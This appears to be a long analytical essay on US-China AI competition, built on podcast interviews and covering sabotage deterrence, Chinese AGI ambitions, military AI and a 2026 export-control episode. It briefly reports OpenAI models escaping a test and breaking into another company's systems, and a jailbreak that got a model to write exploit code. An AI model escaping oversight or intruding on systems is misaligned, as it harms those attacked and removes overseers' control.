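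But the rivalry is older than the controls. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (December 2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs CSET, a think tank on security and technology, said that around 2017 AI people kept giving her technical reasons why there was no AI race with China. She said they were missing that American security officials were already organising their work around competition with China, and that AI was only a small part of it. Schneider remembered people asking whether even talking about the race would speed it up, a worry he dismissed.

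A rivalry that already exists can still get worse. Toner added that American AI companies now cite it to justify everything from faster permits for data centres to avoiding regulation. Amodei had accepted that America can't safely slow down alone, but hoped that a long lead would make it possible. If the lead is only a few months, anyone who opposes a safety law can still argue that slowing down alone is unsafe.

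### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI and Scale AI, doesn't think America can count on a large lead. ChinaTalk's episode *Superintelligence Strategy with Dan Hendrycks* (30 March 2025) discussed whether the US and China can hope for a stable state on the road to AGI. In a paper of the same title, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) draw an analogy with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, a state that launches its missiles expects the enemy to destroy it in return. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that bids for dominance through AI expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

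Hendrycks had explained the reasoning ten days earlier on Lawfare's own podcast, in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than the world's experts at virtually every intellectual task. If OpenAI had an AI that did AI research well, it might go from about 200 researchers to 100,000, all working at a hundred times human speed. If the lab lost control, every country would be in danger. If it kept control, its government might gain a missile shield or a way to find nuclear submarines, which would leave rival countries unsure that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Those rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case.

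They could do it without bombing anyone, by disabling the power plant that feeds a data centre. Hendrycks therefore wants data centres away from cities, so that a power cut would hurt fewer people. He said he was describing where the world might end up, and he did not claim that China was already thinking this way.

Hendrycks and Amodei disagree about secrecy. Amodei wants to keep spies out of the labs to protect the lead. Hendrycks called the US "basically an open book", since an unknown flaw in Slack would let China read the labs' messages. He didn't want the labs to try to become spy-proof, because that would take years, mean losing many of their Chinese staff and make rivals more nervous. He cited the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed mutual inspection for the sake of stability. The two plans are hard to combine because Hendrycks's depends on China seeing enough of American AI to know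 that nobody is about to win.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that states will respond if a rival pulls ahead, but argues that threats of sabotage are unlikely to keep the peace. AI development has no red line as clear as a missile launch, and no good way to monitor one. The essay also questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress, and warns that with such high stakes and so much uncertainty, a government's calculations could change quickly. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal suggests.

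Qian's ChinaTalk article *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* suggests how hard this could be. It describes a state-backed lab in Shanghai that feeds records of its AI agents' work straight back into training. The lab's system found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. At MiniMax, a company with a purely commercial reputation, AI was writing 80 per cent of new code by February 2026. Both look like early steps towards AI that improves itself, which Hendrycks expects rivals to watch for. The Shanghai lab called its system a "self-evolving closed loop", but neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement, the term American labs use, or its Chinese equivalent.

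*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn these threats into stable deterrence. The prediction is plausible, but the policy still needs a solution to the monitoring problem, because a government that can't tell a coding assistant from an attempt to build superintelligence may strike too early or not at all.

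Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), he says that nuclear-security specialists find it very hard to believe such a system could demolish another country's nuclear capabilities. If they are right, a country that is behind has less reason to sabotage its rival or to race.

Toner raised a different doubt, telling Schneider that AI might stay "jagged", an idea she credits to the management scholar Ethan Mollick: very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. That would make it less likely that an automated researcher could make ten years of progress in six months, and it would give governments time to experiment and adapt. She wasn't certain of this, and a single strong ability can be alarming enough. Mythos was so good at hacking that the Trump administration,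 which had been hostile to AI regulation, stepped in to restrict its release. But jagged progress would split the race into several, perhaps one in hacking and another in weapons research, and a country could be ahead in one and behind in another.

### What Chinese developers say they fear

Thompson, a journalist, often hears people in AI safety argue that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't, so America can't. Many who defend this conclusion first say they are not experts on China. ChinaTalk put the question to someone inside a Chinese lab.

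Li manages Z.ai's overseas services and studied AI safety at MIT. When Schneider asked him in October 2025 about people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots, Li said he and his colleagues had read about OpenAI's efforts to prevent this. But he said Z.ai's models weren't yet as good as GPT-5, and "we need to chase first". He added that a new model can behave very differently from the last, so a fix for the current model may soon be useless.

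Nathan Lambert, who was co-hosting, asked about longer-term fears. Li said that software developers were the most afraid, because they used the best tools and could see what those tools did, and that they feared losing their jobs. He knew about the darker American worries from MIT, but he thought most people in China still found AI too unreliable to be frightening. He believed that "there is a wall" that more data would not get past, and that the field needed new model designs.

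Li is only one manager, and he was speaking to foreigners his company wants as customers. But his account fits fairly well with the first step of Amodei's argument, that a lab that is behind puts off safety work until it has caught up. Amodei hoped for six months to make a model safe, while Z.ai takes a few hours to evaluate a model and release it.

Toner had been to Shanghai that year for the World AI Conference. People in AI safety often ask her why the US and China aren't talking about how to avoid a race to superintelligence. She answered that the two countries don't agree on what the problem is. At one discussion she attended, even the Chinese organisers were divided over whether to talk only about superintelligence or about economic development as well.

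### Is China less interested in AGI?

American observers long took comfort in the idea that China wanted useful AI products and had little interest in AGI. Whether China wants AGI is hard to tell, because the Chinese term for it can also mean general-purpose AI, and businesses use it loosely. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian mentions a bar in Shanghai called "AGI Bar". She advises people to ask first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

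Evidence from 2026 suggests that China's leading labs are serious about AGI. In January, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, the founder of Z.ai, the head of Moonshot and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent spoke at a Beijing summit called AGI-Next. According to leaked minutes, Liang told DeepSeek's investors that AGI was the "main quest" and customers a minor matter. Bloomberg had not verified the minutes, as Fortune (2026) noted, but the same report says Liang suspended a funding round partly because the leak frustrated him. A source had already told the South China Morning Post in June that he kept assuring investors of his commitment to AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute described himself to Thompson as an outlier for thinking Chinese firms care more about AGI than most people believe, but his view now looks less unusual.

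Many Chinese researchers imagine a slower route to AGI. Qian found that they often expect it to come through robots that learn by acting in the physical world, and she thinks this is partly because China is short of chips but strong in manufacturing. If she is right, export controls may have steered some of them away from the fast, software-only race that worries Hendrycks. Liang, however, wants self-improving AI research to come first and expects the resulting systems to work out robotics later.

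The case that officials care less about AGI has held up better. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions exploring pathways to AGI and now treats it as separate from general-purpose models. But AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary, and the government's targets for the year are mostly about putting AI to use. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argued the opposite in October 2025. It cited local AGI programmes going back to 2020 and Xi's call to "win the advantage" in AI, and argued that Beijing thinks wide use and frontier research help each other. That is a good reason not to treat the two as alternatives, but a call to win in AI is not necessarily a call to build AGI.

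China seems to have little fear of AGI so far, and the evidence for this is more consistent than the evidence about its ambitions. The dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four hours with investors. Schneider told Mallaby in July 2026 that China's leaders still saw AI as a normal technology, but he thought they could change their minds as abruptly as they had over Covid, when they went from denial to lockdown. He expected that to happen once a Chinese model did something like the Hugging Face break-in, or released secret party documents. He thought an agreement with Washington would then be much easier, and that China might restrain its labs even without one. He gave a 30 per cent chance that alignment would improve enough to prevent any such incident.

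## What does AGI mean for war and government, and how did the host's view change?

Amodei and Hendrycks both expected very powerful AI to bring a great military advantage. On 26 February 2025, a few weeks after Amodei's interview, Schneider put the idea to Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, and Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Horowitz had just left the Pentagon, where he worked on new weapons under President Biden.

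### What AI already does on the battlefield

In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Schneider asked what test result would convince Horowitz that AI was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon. Horowitz thought this was the wrong way to look at AI. He compared it to electricity and the combustion engine, general-purpose technologies that helped armies directly, by making new machines possible, and indirectly, by making countries richer. He allowed that if AGI amounted to 10,000 tireless Einsteins, it might produce aircraft that are harder to see on radar, batteries good enough for energy weapons, or new ways to find submarines. But nobody can tell in advance which of these would come first, and AI might keep improving without a single moment that everyone recognises as AGI.

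Joshi divided military AI into insight, such as finding tanks in satellite images; autonomy, where a machine steers itself; and decision support, which combines phone records, radar and other data to help commanders act faster. He expected the biggest changes from decision support, but his most striking figures were about autonomy. Ukrainian drone operators told him that an elite pilot might hit the target 70 to 75 per cent of the time and an average one 15 to 20 per cent, partly because jamming can cut the signal on the approach. When AI steers the last few hundred metres, or sometimes the last two kilometres, local jammers no longer matter. Joshi put the hit rate with AI steering at over 80 per cent, after about 30 minutes of training.

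At those rates, an average pilot who used to need five to seven drones for each hit would need little more than one. The figures come from conversations with operators and the companies that build the guidance systems, so they are less precise than results from a controlled trial. Still, the effect is notably large for software that only has to recognise an object and fly at it. Joshi doubted that the software would work as well in a crowded city as on an open front where almost anything that moves is a Russian vehicle.

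Horowitz worried more about adoption than invention. He feared that American companies might make the breakthroughs first but China might put them to use before the American government did. He had helped to drive Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Moving 0.05 per cent of the defence budget into it took more than 40 briefings to Congress. When Joshi mentioned that Britain's Royal Air Force expects no viable autonomous fighter before 2040, Horowitz guessed that the planners were underestimating AI but might be right about how long it takes to design, fund and build an aircraft.

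### Would a country attack to stop a rival's AGI?

Schneider asked whether China might strike first if it thought America was close to AGI. Horowitz said this would make sense only if reaching AGI brought a sudden jump in power, coming second was worthless, and China could see American progress well enough to know what to hit and when. He doubted all three conditions. He argued that a government with even a little doubt that AGI would cancel out its nuclear weapons would do better to try to catch up than to start a war with a nuclear power. He added that attacks without a crisis first are almost unknown in military history.

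Schneider largely agreed. He said the Soviet Union had taken years to build a hydrogen bomb after America did, whereas DeepSeek had shown that a rival could catch up in about three months. The small gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 supports him, since a country that expects to catch up within months has little reason to go to war.

He thought Israel's campaign against Iran's nuclear programme might be a better guide. It involved assassinations and Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian equipment. Horowitz replied that Stuxnet had been very hard to pull off, and that destroying one data centre would not stop AI research while many others remained. He added that the risk of war, which made a missile strike unattractive, would also apply if China were caught harming American researchers. Horowitz also distrusted the argument because its supporters could answer every objection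 with a new scenario, so nothing could prove them wrong. A month later, Hendrycks appeared on the show with his theory of deterrence by sabotage, which depends on sabotage being fairly easy.

Horowitz's case is strong if governments are as cautious and uncertain as he is. But a leader who wrongly believes that AGI is a finish line could still act on that belief. The Trump administration's turn to regulation after Mythos suggests that a government can come to see a single model as a threshold, though restricting a model is a much less drastic step than starting a war.

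### Can belief in AGI become an excuse?

Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology and national security policy in Biden's White House and then became Anthropic's head of national security policy. He knew the government's side, but he was also speaking for a company that would benefit from the policies he recommended. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded on 4 September 2025 and released that October, he described three races with China: to build the best models, to spread American AI around the world, and to use AI in the economy and national security. He argued that chips matter in all three.

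Chhabra expected "transformative capabilities" within three years. He suggested that even a 60 or 70 per cent chance of this should change American grand strategy. He didn't define "transformative", but he gave examples of what AI could already do. Anthropic's engineers used its coding model for about 90 per cent of their tasks. The company also had a demonstration suggesting that an attacker could repeat the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax with less than 50 cents' worth of AI use.

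Some of the sceptics he met in Washington had found a particular new model disappointing. Others pointed out that businesses were adopting AI more slowly than enthusiasts had predicted, or that it had made little difference to manufacturing. Chhabra answered that three years earlier many people would not have believed the 90 per cent figure. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI has stalled, but a weaker answer to the doubts about adoption, which Horowitz shared, because a company that makes a coding tool is where one would expect people to use it most.

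Schneider then raised what he called "AGI and nihilism". A country that expects to get Dr Manhattan, the nearly all-powerful superhero of the comic *Watchmen*, out of a data centre in a few years might see no reason to build munitions factories or put up with annoying allies. Schneider heard echoes of this attitude in Amodei's writing, though he didn't think Amodei accepted all of it.

Chhabra thought AI might soon bring new materials and manufacturing methods, though he didn't expect nanobots to save the world next year. He therefore thought it showed some humility not to assume that America should simply build more of what it has now. He also accepted that deterrence fails if an enemy thinks America will run out of munitions a couple of weeks into a war. In his view, the country would have to strengthen its present forces while it prepared for very different ones. Chhabra thus conceded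 Schneider's main point, but his answer gives a defence minister little help in dividing a budget between missiles and a technology that might make them obsolete.

Schneider asked himself whether he would trade the alliance with Japan for a better frontier model, and answered "Probably not." He thought ruining relations with other important countries would probably harm America more this century than falling behind on a benchmark. Chhabra said America could both keep its allies and lead in AI, provided the White House worked hard at diplomacy and allies trusted American AI. Nine months later, the US government cut all its allies off from Anthropic's best models without warning.

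### Live on Tuesday, offline on Friday

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for cyber defence work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 pm that Friday barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The government gave no specific details of its security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (2026).

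The Commerce Department had sent an "is-informed" letter. Ordinarily an agency has to announce a new rule and invite comments. With one of these letters, Lawfare explained, the department can tell a single company that a product immediately needs an export licence. The department had sent some to chip companies shortly before the October 2022 controls, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023).

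The letter stopped service inside America because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic couldn't reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Lawfare found the legal basis at least plausible on its face. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raised more doubts, because Fable's users receive answers, but the department had put the licence requirement on the models themselves. The department may have been trying to control access to answers that did not exist yet, though it had previously said that merely potential access is not a "release"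 of technology.

ChinaTalk published its emergency episode with Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, on 16 June, before most of this was clear. McGuire had not seen the letter and admitted he couldn't judge how serious the security problem was. According to the episode, the cause was apparently a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

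Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed the link to Amazon but didn't mention a call. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, in its own defence, but it named the models, so outsiders with access to Amazon's report could check the results.

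The government backed down in stages. On 26 June it exempted a list of approved organisations from needing a licence for Mythos. The exemption letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, expressly included their foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies benefited, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable came back the next day.

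In return, Anthropic promised to look for weaknesses itself, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). It had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also flagged more harmless coding requests.

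### McGuire's case for rules and a longer lead

McGuire thought the administration was right to regulate powerful models but was doing it badly. An executive order of 2 June had set up an officially voluntary safety scheme. Ten days later, the letter suggested that the scheme was compulsory, and the standards for testing models were classified. Other labs now had to wonder whether one reported flaw would shut them down too. McGuire said that if investors came to believe it would, they might doubt that the huge sums going into data centres would pay off.

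He wanted the government to say openly what companies could release at home and abroad. He expected the government to end up with tiers of access, as it has for advanced weapons. The government and the most important American companies would get access first, then other companies, and then perhaps close allies.

Amodei wanted a larger lead over China to give labs time to make their models safe. McGuire also wanted a larger lead, to give officials time to write good rules. The Biden administration had spent a year discussing its rule on chip exports, and that rule covered only the international side of the problem. He argued that if the two countries are nearly tied, Washington will regulate in a rush.

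A longer lead would give officials more time to think, but they may waste it. America was ahead throughout 2025, and the administration used very little of that time to prepare. McGuire himself blamed the confusion on a year and a half of inaction.

Under the settlement, the government and the company worked together, as he had urged, but the commitments covered only that company. He had asked for general rules, and Anthropic also called for regulation that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

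A quarrel between Anthropic and the administration makes the episode harder to interpret. Bove recounts that the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. McGuire suspected that the administration might have treated OpenAI or Google more gently. He acknowledged that a collaborative system works only for companies within American jurisdiction. If the government took its own reasoning about Fable seriously, he could not see how it could permit an open-weight model as capable as Mythos.

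### How Schneider's view changed

In February 2025, Schneider told Joshi and Horowitz that Amodei's account of AGI did not adequately address how hard the science would be, or how hard it would be to get armies to use the results. He said he would believe in a near-term effect on war when somebody showed him a breakthrough in materials that could go into a weapon. In September he told Chhabra it was hard to imagine anyone pulling the equivalent of a nuclear weapon "out of a hat" with current technology, but said this might change if progress sped up.

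Schneider sounded different by 16 June 2026. "I spent a while not believing in this stuff," he told McGuire, just after mentioning AI that improves itself and models that are good at hacking. He said regulation hadn't really mattered until Mythos, but now it did, and he was getting more pessimistic about whether the American system could keep up. The government's main office for testing models had an annual budget smaller than two weeks' pay for the basketball player Jalen Brunson. Schneider trusted the security chiefs of Amazon, Google and the big banks to use an early warning well, but he was more worried about parts of society with less money and fewer engineers.

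His confidence in the labs fell a month later, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. He told Mallaby that a week earlier he would have assumed the labs had enough incentive and skill to deal with such problems themselves. He would have expected them to respond to a model they couldn't fully control by moving staff and computing power to safety until they could. Now he thought that if this wasn't happening, "someone's going to need to make it happen."

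He wondered whether the stock market could do it. Mallaby guessed that OpenAI's shares would have fallen by 15 per cent if the company had been public, and Schneider suggested that labs might need a fall like that to take the cost seriously. But he also saw why they would resist an outside regulator. The difference between first and second place might be worth $250 billion, so the company in second place would have good reason to object to any rule that kept it there.

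Schneider had asked for new materials in weapons, but Mythos, a model that could hack, seems to have changed his view. Horowitz's obstacles to adoption matter least in hacking, since an attacker doesn't need a factory or an appropriation from Congress. The administration also changed course after Mythos. Schneider told Mallaby that its officials hadn't previously believed AI was as strange and disruptive as its creators thought.

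His remark about not believing can't fully describe his views, though, because his 2023 grant application had already mentioned the catastrophic risks of AGI. Unless he wrote that only to please donors, he may have taken the danger seriously in principle without expecting it soon. He also remained fairly hopeful in July 2026. He told Mallaby that cybersecurity specialists expected two or three awkward years, followed by much safer software. When Mallaby asked about biological weapons, he had no good answer and suggested inviting another guest.

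### Explaining AI risk to security specialists

Schneider usually explains these dangers through things his audience already knows. ChinaTalk introduced an earlier episode with Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, as a discussion of why AI safety matters for national security. Its topics included weapons so horrible that people chose not to use them, and supply chains as a form of arms control.

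Chhabra defended a large lead by citing CoCom, the committee through which America and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. He said its members did not aim to stay just two generations ahead of the Soviets, an idea that became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Schneider described AI companions as an espionage risk. He claimed that 30 per cent of the AI companions Americans use come from companies based in China, and warned that their chat logs could reveal more than a stolen SF-86, the application form for a security clearance.

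Some of these comparisons are useful. Schneider told McGuire that a government knows a fighter jet's range and speed years before it decides who may buy one, whereas a model can surprise its makers once many more people start using it, which makes approving a model harder. Comparisons with nuclear weapons have been less useful, and Schneider complained in early 2025 that people used them lazily. Horowitz returned that October with Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon colleague, for ChinaTalk's *Second Breakfast* (2025), whose full title includes "AI Nuke Analogies Stink". By June 2026 Schneider was placing AI somewhere between nuclear power and electricity.

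Most of these comparisons involve an enemy, a thief or a customer. They work well for jailbreaks, where a person tricks a model into doing harm, but less well for alignment, where the model may do something nobody asked for. Schneider asked Chhabra, an Anthropic executive, about munitions, allies, lawyers and biotechnology, but not about how the company finds out whether its models have learned the goals it meant to teach them. He mentioned alignment only briefly with Mallaby, saying people had kept telling him it was coming under control.

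These interviews cover who might steal or misuse a model in detail, but include very little about how researchers train models to be honest, look inside them for hidden aims, or test whether they behave differently when nothing suggests they are being monitored. Researchers call this work alignment, but the word can mean something else in Washington. According to Bove, when Fable came back, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

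Restricting access by nationality might let the government keep a model away from a Chinese hacker, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's models in July, because they were still at OpenAI.
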